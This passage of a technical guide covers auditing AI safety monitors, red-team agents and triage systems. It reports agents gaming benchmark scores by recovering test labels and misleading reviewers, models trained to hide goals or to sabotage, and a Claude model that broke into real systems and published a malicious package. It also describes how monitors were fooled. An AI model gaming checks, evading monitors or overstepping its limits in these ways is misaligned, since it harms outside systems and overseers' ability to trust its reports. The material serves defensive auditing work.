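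The experiment covered one starting model and one kind of task, with a few dozen training runs. Qwen rarely fooled the stronger monitors, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when it does. The probes read Qwen's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so their decline came from changes in the text, not in Qwen's activations. A probe that reads the activations of the model being trained could decline for either reason. Aether didn't measure how often one monitor catches what another misses, so the results don't give a conditional miss rate.

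Aether's researchers think that training against one kind of monitor and checking with another will often be fine, but they found it hard to predict which monitors would weaken together. For example, they could not have guessed whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that a held-out monitor still works after training, rather than accept a developer's assurance that it never trained against that monitor.

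### When an AI builder optimises a benchmark

Tuning a tool on the benchmark used to certify it can also make its score meaningless, and AI builders can do this very quickly. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that developed training methods for other models. These agents didn't build monitors, so their success rates don't carry over to safety tools, but the ways their scores became unreliable probably do.

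In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weak one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a copy trained on correct labels. According to Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

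The agents never saw the test labels, only the score that a separate server returned for their predictions. But they could submit as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next, so the test set became a *validation set*, which developers use to choose between versions. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. On mathematics problems, an agent ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer because it was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these attempts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

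Limiting the number of submissions stopped the attempts only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and continued the attempts. Test data from a different source didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the harder held-out problems.

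Tests on entirely new tasks were more informative. The agents had developed their methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods, and the method they name had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 result would hold in production.

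A test set can also be too easy because the builder wrote it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of a model's misbehaviour, generates similar cases and trains the model on some of them. It sets aside the most unusual types of case as a test. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the trained model failed 5.3% of the agent's test. On an established sycophancy benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but anyone who saw only the agent's test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

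### Withheld benchmarks and a separate audit

Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed the study in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) to make such shortcuts harder. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean of its progress on each benchmark, so it scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved.

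The data for another benchmark was in a user account that the agents couldn't open. On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further tests. They point out that this made it a validation set, so they needed a separate test for the chosen method. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions the trained model over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

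Scoring on several benchmarks mattered because a large gain on one did not carry over to the others. A team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

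| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Middle-ranked methods made the models much safer in the audit than bottom-ranked ones did, but top-ranked methods were little better than middle-ranked ones. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the real improvement had stopped or only slowed. Some of the top method's lead is also luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

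A check for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved each method (some cases fell into more than one category). Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the flagged cases, so the true share could be higher.

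The audit was only partly independent, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and judged the answers. In a separate experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly on Petri's scores. The trained model's Petri alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Because the model was trained on Petri's scores, a good score was no longer an independent check.

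Chen and colleagues also note that the benchmarks and the audit only approximate behaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. The check for lost ability covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and it could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases.

The study also shows why a retest must include harmless requests. In experiments on a single benchmark of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on the benchmark, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods.

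### Guards that revise themselves

Some guards change during use without anyone deciding to update them. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) describes one such system for software agents. After every task, the system revises its written rules and its memory of past cases. Less often, it retrains the guard model on the accumulated verdicts and feedback. This retraining penalizes calling an unsafe action safe more heavily than calling a safe action unsafe. The agent's own model stays fixed.

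An auditor can copy the researchers' test of the system. The system learned from 512 tasks in order, and then the researchers froze the rules. They used 200 validation tasks to choose a version of the retrained guard, froze that too, and ran the whole system on 300 held-out tasks, some of which came from four scenarios it had never encountered. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.67% of the held-out tasks, compared with 24.33% for the same agent with an ordinary fixed guard.

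Nearly all of this improvement came from the rules and memory, since the rate was also 7.67% without the retrained guard. Learning from all 1,024 tasks before the test lowered the rate to 5.67%, a difference of about six tasks in 300. On a separate benchmark of agent records, retraining lowered the guard's miss rate from 27.3% to 24.5% but raised its false alarm rate from 10.4% to 11.7%. That may be a good trade, but the client should know about it.

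The benchmarks gave the system official feedback on whether each outcome was safe. A deployed guard often has only its own verdicts to learn from, so wrong verdicts can become precedents. Yang (2026) measured this in *AgentTrust*, using a language-model judge that decides whether an agent's action is safe and stores its verdicts for later use. Storing every verdict raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on cases where harmful and harmless actions look alike, and it could spoil the results for a whole category of cases. Storing a verdict only when two judges agreed raised accuracy by 13 points, and the share of correct entries in the memory rose from 70% to 97%.

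Errors that both judges make still enter the memory, so an auditor should have people check a random sample of the stored cases, including some that both judges approved as safe. Yang's results come from replaying recorded actions, not from live traffic, so they don't show what happens if an attacker feeds such a guard misleading cases.

If a safety tool revises itself, a copy needs to be saved at each audit. Otherwise nobody can rerun the version that passed or find out which later change weakened the tool.

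### When an update changes what the tool reads

A tool can fail after an update to a model it depends on, even if its own code and weights haven't changed. Many classifiers take *embeddings* as input, which are lists of numbers that another model computes to represent a text. If an update to that model changes the numbers, the classifier still applies the rule it learned from the previous ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested this by adding small perturbations to the embeddings that safety classifiers read. A perturbation of size 0.02, which they equate to rotating the embedding by about one degree, reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with high confidence. An alarm set to go off when average confidence drops sharply could therefore miss the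 failure.

These perturbations were artificial, so the result doesn't show how far a real update moves the embeddings or whether the movement is harmful. An auditor can measure this by running the same labelled texts through the old and new versions and comparing the embeddings and the classifier's errors. The developer can also keep the old embedding model just for the classifier, as Aether did for its probes. This prevents drift in the embeddings, though the supervised system's text may still change.

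The probe in Anthropic's 2026 Constitutional Classifiers reads the activations of the Claude model it guards. Running an old copy of Claude just to supply those activations would use up much of the compute that the probe saves, so the probe needs retesting, and probably retraining, after every update to Claude.

### When to retest and what to keep fixed

These results suggest the following schedule. The intervals in the last two rows are judgement calls and should be shorter for a tool that guards against serious harm.

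| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the supervised system on this tool's score, or on another monitor's | The joint test on new outputs, at several points during training and at the end; people also read a sample of unflagged outputs |
| The supervised system changes for any other reason | The joint test on new outputs, at the deployed threshold |
| The tool's weights, prompt, written policy or threshold change | The joint test, plus harmless lookalikes |
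| The model that supplies embeddings or activations changes | Both of the above, before release |
| A self-revising guard has handled another 500 tasks | The joint test on a frozen copy, plus a human check of its memory |
| Three months pass without a known change | A sample of live traffic and cases from recent incidents |

The monitors in Aether's experiment usually weakened gradually, so a developer who tests at several points during training may find the problem before spending the whole training budget.

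For a fair comparison, the auditor uses the same test cases, labels, grader and settings as in the first audit. A new grader could change the measured miss rate even if neither the tool nor the system had changed. The auditor also keeps copies of the old tool and the old system, or at least the old system's outputs, because a vendor may withdraw a model.

These copies help to find the cause when several things change at once. Suppose that a release updates both the tool and the system, and the joint miss rate rises from 4.0% to 5.8%. The auditor runs all four combinations:

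| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| New system | 6.2% | 5.8% |

The new tool does better than the old one with either system, so going back to the old tool would make things worse. The increase comes from the new system.

Using the same requests also makes small changes easier to detect, because the comparison depends only on requests whose results changed. If 12 of 1,000 requests newly get past both systems and 3 no longer do, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A difference of nine between two separate samples of 1,000 would probably go undetected. But a fixed set can't show how the tool handles new kinds of attack, so each retest also needs fresh cases.

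### How repeated use spends a held-out test

A held-out test loses value each time its result influences a decision, even if nobody trains on its cases. Suppose a tool must miss no more than 3 of 300 harmful cases to pass, and its true miss rate is 2%, twice the rate the test is meant to allow. This tool has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten versions that are no better but miss different cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

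If everyone knows how many versions the developer will submit, a stricter pass mark can compensate for luck, but not fully for a builder that learns from the scores, as the agents did when they recovered labels from the server. The evaluator can make learning from scores harder by returning only a pass or fail, or a rounded score, and by never revealing which cases failed.

Dividing the cases by use gives better protection:

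- **Development cases** are open to the developer, who can use them without limit.
- **Repeat cases** stay with the auditor and serve for comparisons between versions. The auditor records every use and gradually replaces them.
- **Sealed cases** come in batches, and the auditor opens one batch for each release decision. An opened batch then joins the development cases.

Each batch should contain whole sources or kinds of attack that the developer hasn't seen. If the batches were split at random, the first would show the developer what the others look like.

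Sealing cases in batches makes each result less precise. A single test on 1,200 sealed harmful cases with no joint misses would give an upper bound of 0.25% on the joint miss rate. Splitting the same cases into four batches of 300 allows four independent tests, but each can give a bound no lower than 1%. A client who expects frequent updates therefore has to budget for new labelled cases or accept a weaker guarantee at each release.

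## Auditing red-team agents and triage systems

When a classifier misses a harmful request in a labeled test set, the auditor can count the miss. A red-team agent, however, reports only the weaknesses it finds, so the auditor can't tell from its report how many it missed. A triage system may close thousands of alerts a day, and a serious alert closed by mistake looks like the rest until someone reopens it. To measure how much these tools miss, an auditor has to plant failures in advance or estimate how many remain unseen.

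Before using a red-team agent's count of successes for anything, the auditor has people confirm the reported findings and merge the duplicates. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, describes a red-team program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scorer searched for. The paper estimates that scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a scorer reports 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only 14% of its reported successes are real.

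### Planting known flaws

A planted-flaw test works much like the test of research reviewers described earlier, but the flaws are in the supervised system:

1. Make several copies of the system, build one known flaw into each, and leave some copies clean.
2. Trigger each flaw directly to confirm that it exists.
3. Run the red-team agent several times on every copy without telling it which copies are clean.
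4. Record how often it finds each type of flaw and what it reports about the clean copies.

The detection rate for each flaw matters more than the average. Suppose an agent finds 22% of planted flaws in a single run. If it has a 22% chance of finding any given flaw, ten independent runs will find about 92% of them. But if it finds the same 22% every time, ten runs will find no more flaws than a single run.

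The number of flaws in each copy matters too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how many known vulnerabilities language models could find in a file of code. On one set of files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. An auditor who plants one flaw per copy may therefore overestimate the share an agent would find in a system with many flaws.

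The clean copies show how much an auditor can conclude when the agent finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the calculation:

odds of a flaw after a clean run = odds before × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the chance that the agent reports the flaw in a system that has it, and q₀ is the chance that it does so in a system that doesn't. Suppose the probability of a flaw is 50% before the audit. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a clean run, in which the agent doesn't report the flaw, lowers that probability to 10%. If q₀ is 85% instead, a clean run lowers it only to 40%, although the agent is just as likely to find a real flaw. If q₁ is 22% and q₀ is zero, a clean run lowers it only to 44%.

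### Anthropic's auditing agents

In 2025, Anthropic tested three agents on models with planted flaws:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers specify | 88% of its tests told models with the behaviour from models without it |
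| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour in hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluation agent's 88% and the red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10 are not comparable, because the evaluation agent was told what to look for. With only ten behaviours, the red-teaming agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. That agent also produced many conversations that a person had to review.

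Anthropic had earlier given the investigator's task to four teams of researchers, and three found the hidden goal. The teams probably did better than a single agent, but four teams are too few to show that people do better than the pooled agents. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same task, so the agent may do worse on other hidden goals.

A reader's comment on Anthropic's announcement points out that the agents missed the same two behaviours: deliberately doing poor research, and writing code that just returns the answers a test expects. The reader worried that these are among the more dangerous of the ten. Both occur only in particular tasks, and Anthropic says the evaluation agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The agents could have missed both because they are rare, even if the agents share no weakness.

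### How the result depends on the planted flaw

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested an auditing agent on a much larger collection of models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using four training methods, producing 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard because it doesn't penalise false alarms.

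The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. A developer who tested a red-team agent only on the first kind of model would greatly overestimate its ability.

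The agent's tools also changed which behaviours it found. One set of tools included summaries from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditing program that Chen and colleagues used on their trained models:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
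| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The overall rates differ by less than five points, but each set of tools was much better on one of the two behaviours. The agent questioned the model about a third as often when it had read Petri's summaries. Two finders are therefore more likely to investigate different behaviours if neither sees the other's results until both have finished.

A red-team agent can miss a flaw because it never triggers it, or because it triggers it but doesn't recognise it. In one example of the second kind, a model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery. An auditor should record the two kinds of miss separately, because more varied prompts will help only with the first.

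Testing with planted flaws has limits that planting more of them doesn't remove. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arose gradually. The base model may also have unplanted flaws, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them. The most serious limit is that someone has to think of a flaw in order to plant it. If the people who choose the flaws and the builder model that wrote the agent overlook the same kind of failure, the agent can find every planted flaw and still miss that kind entirely.

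Coverage scores have the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six listed in advance, in which the agent finds something, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the system is vulnerable to other kinds of threat. Audits can also miss harmful behaviour because, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditing models often refuse to play a malicious user, or play one too weakly to draw that behaviour out, which makes the system under test look safer than it is.

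### Estimating what nobody found

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of real failures, including those nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose a red-team agent finds 60 failures, a human team finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The team found 24 of the agent's 60, or 40%. If the team was equally likely to find the failures that the agent missed, its own 40 are also 40% of the total:

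estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different failures, so about 24 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. With an overlap this small, the total could be anywhere from roughly 80 to 120, even if the method's assumptions hold. The estimate also depends heavily on how reviewers match failures. If a reviewer treats six of the 24 common failures as different because the wording differs, the estimate rises to 133.

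The assumption most likely to fail is that the two searches are independent. Suppose that there are really 200 failures, and that 120 of them are hard for both the agent and the team to find:

| Kind of failure | Number | Agent finds | Team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 80 | 56 | 34 | 23.8 |
| Hard to find | 120 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24.0 |

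The auditor sees the same 60, 40 and 24 as before and again estimates 100, half the true number. Both finders tend to find the same easy failures, so the overlap is large and the search looks more complete than it is. If there were another 50 failures that neither could find, the estimate would still be 100.

The size of the error follows from the covariance that Eckhardt and Lee's analysis uses for joint misses. Let *N* be the true number of failures, *a* and *b* the average chances that the agent and the team find one, and *C* the covariance between those chances across failures. Then, approximately:

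estimated total = *N* ÷ (1 + *C* ÷ (*a* × *b*))

In the table, *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *C* is 0.06, so the estimate is 200 ÷ 2 = 100. The estimate is too low when *C* is positive and too high when it is negative. *C* can be negative if the two finders divide the work, with the agent attacking the software and the team trying to trick the chatbot. An auditor should therefore have both finders search the same areas and, if they are likely to share blind spots, treat the estimate as a minimum.

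Planted flaws can help check whether the agent and the team tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the auditor plants 20 flaws, and the agent misses 8 and the team misses 10. If their misses are independent, they should have about 4 in common. If they have 7 in common, they probably also tend to miss the same real flaws, which would make the capture-recapture estimate too low.

A second finder from the same model family is cheap but may miss the same failures as the first, so a human team or another company's testers are a better choice. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and a similar exercise could supply the two lists if both sides agreed on how to match their findings.

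With only one agent, the auditor can compare repeated runs. Suppose ten runs find 90 different failures, 30 of them in only one run and 15 in exactly two. Chao's estimator then gives at least 30² ÷ (2 × 15) = 30 failures that the runs missed. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies such estimators to music, explains that the result is a lower bound. Here it covers only failures that the same agent could find with more runs, not those it can never find. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its data barely cover.

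The auditor should calculate the figures from the original lists. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent had instructions to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of unique documents in several sources. It named the method in its work but scaled up a small sample instead, and did not use the data it needed for matching.

### A real miss: Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

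Anthropic's pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never included a security exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added such exercises. In a simulated one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The auditing program could expose the behaviour easily once someone had thought of the scenario. The percentages are a weaker guide to behaviour in real use, because the program actively tries to provoke harm and the models caused it only when they correctly believed that some part of the situation was fake.

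Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the earlier alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers the choice a mistake.

The missing scenario is weak evidence that the auditor and the model share a blind spot. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, so a lineage table would mark the pair *family*. But people also decide what an audit covers, and they hadn't thought of this scenario either. Attributing the gap to shared lineage would require evidence that an unrelated agent tried such a scenario when Anthropic's did not.

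One of Anthropic's monitors provides better evidence of a shared failure. Mythos 5 had repeatedly and wrongly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, made the same mistake by accepting this. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

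Even so, the monitor may have been misled more by the reasoning it read than by its shared lineage with the agent. When Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only about 1% of cases. The fresh copies were asked directly, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but they show that the model could recognise the evidence in another context. An unrelated monitor that read the same reasoning might have been misled too.

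Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the monitor flagged the model because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Given only the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing. An auditor should test a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

### Findings that never reach a person

The incidents also exposed a triage failure. Anthropic found the first three by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of records containing the fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

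Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also known in advance, so they may have influenced the design of the search.

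A red-team agent's summary can also hide its findings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work openly, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to pick out the saboteurs. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

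The automated auditor had found the evidence against the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall summary left the sabotage out. The sabotage also didn't stand out in the average scores, because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the averages would have been enough to reveal it if the harmless versions had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. They did not test saboteurs that try to hide.

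An auditor can check whether findings are lost between stages by tracking known ones. If a red-team agent triggers 50 planted flaws, the auditor counts how many appear in the notes, in the summary and in the report that people read. A drop from 45 in the notes to 12 in the report would suggest that findings are being lost in the summary, which more red-teaming would not fix.

### Sampling closed alerts

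The most direct test of a triage system is to have people read a random sample of the alerts it closed. Suppose it closes 9,800 of 10,000 alerts, and people read 300 of the closed ones and find them all harmless. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the closed alerts, or about 98, could still be serious.

The miss rate depends on how many serious alerts the system passed on. If 50 of the 200 alerts it passed to staff were serious, 98 missed ones would mean a miss rate of 66%. To bring the upper limit down to about 10 missed alerts, or a miss rate of 17%, people would have to read about 2,500 closed alerts, a large share of the total, and find nothing serious.

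| Closed alerts read, all harmless | Serious alerts that could remain | Highest miss rate, if staff received 50 serious alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 17% |

If the sample of 300 had contained two serious alerts, the best estimate would be 65 serious alerts among all the closed ones, with an upper limit of about 206.

Reading only the alerts that the system almost passed on is a good way to find individual mistakes, but auditors learn little about the rest from it. If people read all 1,000 closed alerts that scored just below the threshold, they would still need a random sample of the other 8,800. Even if all 300 alerts in that sample were harmless, up to 88 of the 8,800 could be serious. Some of the worst misses may score far below the threshold, like the attacks that Majhi and colleagues' classifiers confidently labelled harmless.

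Random sampling becomes impractical when serious cases are extremely rare. The first stage of Anthropic's search set aside about 472 million records. Even if a random sample of 3,000 of them contained no serious records, there could still be up to 472,000 in the full set. Auditors can learn more by planting known serious records among the ordinary ones and counting how many the system passes on. If it passed on all 300 planted records of different kinds, auditors could estimate that the miss rate for those kinds was at most about 1%, but the test wouldn't measure the miss rate for kinds that nobody planted.

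Some triage systems rank alerts without closing any. If staff can read only 200 alerts a day, a serious alert ranked 900th is still missed. For these systems, the auditor measures the share of planted alerts that reach the top 200 on both busy and average days.

People reviewing a sample of closed alerts should read each original alert before the system's reason for closing it. Mixing in some alerts that the system escalated helps keep reviewers from expecting every alert to be harmless. A model can do a first reading to save time, but one related to the triage system may approve the same mistaken closures.

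## Deciding what to change and whether to accept the tool

After an audit, the client can accept the tool, have the developer change it, or buy another. In the earlier test of 1,000 harmful requests, the supervised system answered 100. The tool missed 8% of all requests but 40 of those 100, so the system and the tool both failed on 4% of requests. Suppose this tool is related to the system, and an unrelated tool misses 15% of all requests, independently of the system. The unrelated tool would miss 15 of the 100, so it and the system would both fail on 1.5% of requests. The 95% intervals are about 2.9% to 5.4% for the related tool and 0.8% to 2.5% for the unrelated one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

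### When the related tool is still the better choice

False alarms and running costs can reverse this ranking. Suppose the service handles a million requests a month, 1,000 of them harmful. Each time a tool blocks a harmless request that the system would have answered, the service loses $0.50 in staff time and business. The related tool costs $3,000 a month to run and the unrelated one $5,000.

| | Related tool | Unrelated tool | Both together |
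|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own miss rate | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Joint misses a month | 40 | 15 | 6 |
| Added false alarms | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Monthly cost, without the harm from misses | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |

The last column assumes that the two tools miss requests independently of each other and raise their false alarms on different requests.

The unrelated tool costs $12,000 more than the related one and prevents 25 joint misses, or about $480 for each. That is worth paying if a joint miss means a fraudulent payment of $5,000, but not if it means a wrongful refund of $60. The choice also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, preventing a joint miss would cost about $48, and the unrelated tool would be the better choice even for $60 refunds. Some harms, such as help with building a weapon, can't sensibly be priced. For those,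 the client should first set a limit on joint misses and then compare the costs of the tools that meet it.

The comparison is fairer if both thresholds are set to give the same false alarm rate. The unrelated tool fails independently, so its conditional miss rate equals its own miss rate, and it lets through less than the related tool only if that rate is below 40%. If cutting its added false alarms to 1% raised its miss rate to 45%, its joint miss rate would be 4.5%, and the related tool would be better on every measure.

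The related tool may also be safer if the system's refusals could weaken. Of the 900 requests the system refuses, the related tool misses 40 and the unrelated tool misses 135. If an update made the system answer a random third of those 900, about 53 requests would get past both the system and the related tool, compared with 60 for the unrelated tool.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Replacing the base model is only one way to reduce joint misses, and it helps only if the base model is the cause.

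| Remedy | Cause it addresses | When it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Another base model | A weakness that the tool inherited | The requests are hard for every model |
| Other training data | Kinds of case that the builder model never wrote or a filter removed | The base model cannot interpret such cases |
| Human labels for the weak groups | Wrong labels in the training data | People disagree about the right label |
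| Different evidence for the tool | The tool and the system rely on the same misleading record | No other record exists |
| A fixed rule or program | Errors about facts that software can check | The decision needs judgement |
| Human review of a sample | Causes that nobody has identified | The sample is small and failures are rare |

Switching to another base model may not help much, since judges from different model families still made similar errors in Kohli's panel. Developers may try this first because another model is easy to buy, but a client should run the joint test on the replacement before paying for the switch.

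It is easy to confuse a need for new training data with a need for new labels. If the training data has no requests in indirect wording, the tool needs examples of them. If the data has many that the builder model mislabelled as harmless, adding more examples labelled by that model will make the problem worse, and people should relabel the existing ones. Labelling only the groups with many joint misses reduces the work.

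Changing what the tool reads can help even when its model stays the same. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* found that monitors reading the same record tended to be fooled into approving the same bad actions, which is a reason to give them different evidence. For a payments agent, one monitor could read the invoice and another the company's own record of the supplier.

A program is the best remedy where it can check the fact directly, as with Xu's 20-line privacy check. In the 1,000-request example, 36 of the 40 joint misses were requests in cipher, so a program that recognised all encoded text and held it for staff would leave only four. If 0.4% of harmless requests also contain encoded text, perhaps because programmers paste it in, the related tool and the program would together add 1.4% false alarms, and preventing each joint miss would cost about $55. Adding the program is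 much cheaper than switching to the unrelated tool and lets fewer harmful requests through. However, an attacker can try an encoding that the program doesn't recognise.

Human review of a random sample prevents little harm. If people read 5% of the requests that get past both the system and the tool, they will find about two of the 40 joint misses. But reviewers can discover a kind of failure nobody thought to test for, and the developer can then choose a more specific remedy. Any of these changes requires a retest.

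### An analysis of layered defences

Developers face a similar choice when they combine several safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that research should often favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that fail less often. In the paper's example, ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail once in ten billion times.

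Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI models, which means making them act as people intend. They asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models develop a strong tendency to deceive early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
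- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Uses another model's ratings, based on written principles | 6 |
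| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 |
| Debate | Trains models to argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a model learns from the combined result | 2 |
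| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The table lists 27 of the 49 combinations as failures and three as unclear. The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, and all three fail under the same five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, but nobody has shown that developers can combine them in practice. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI.

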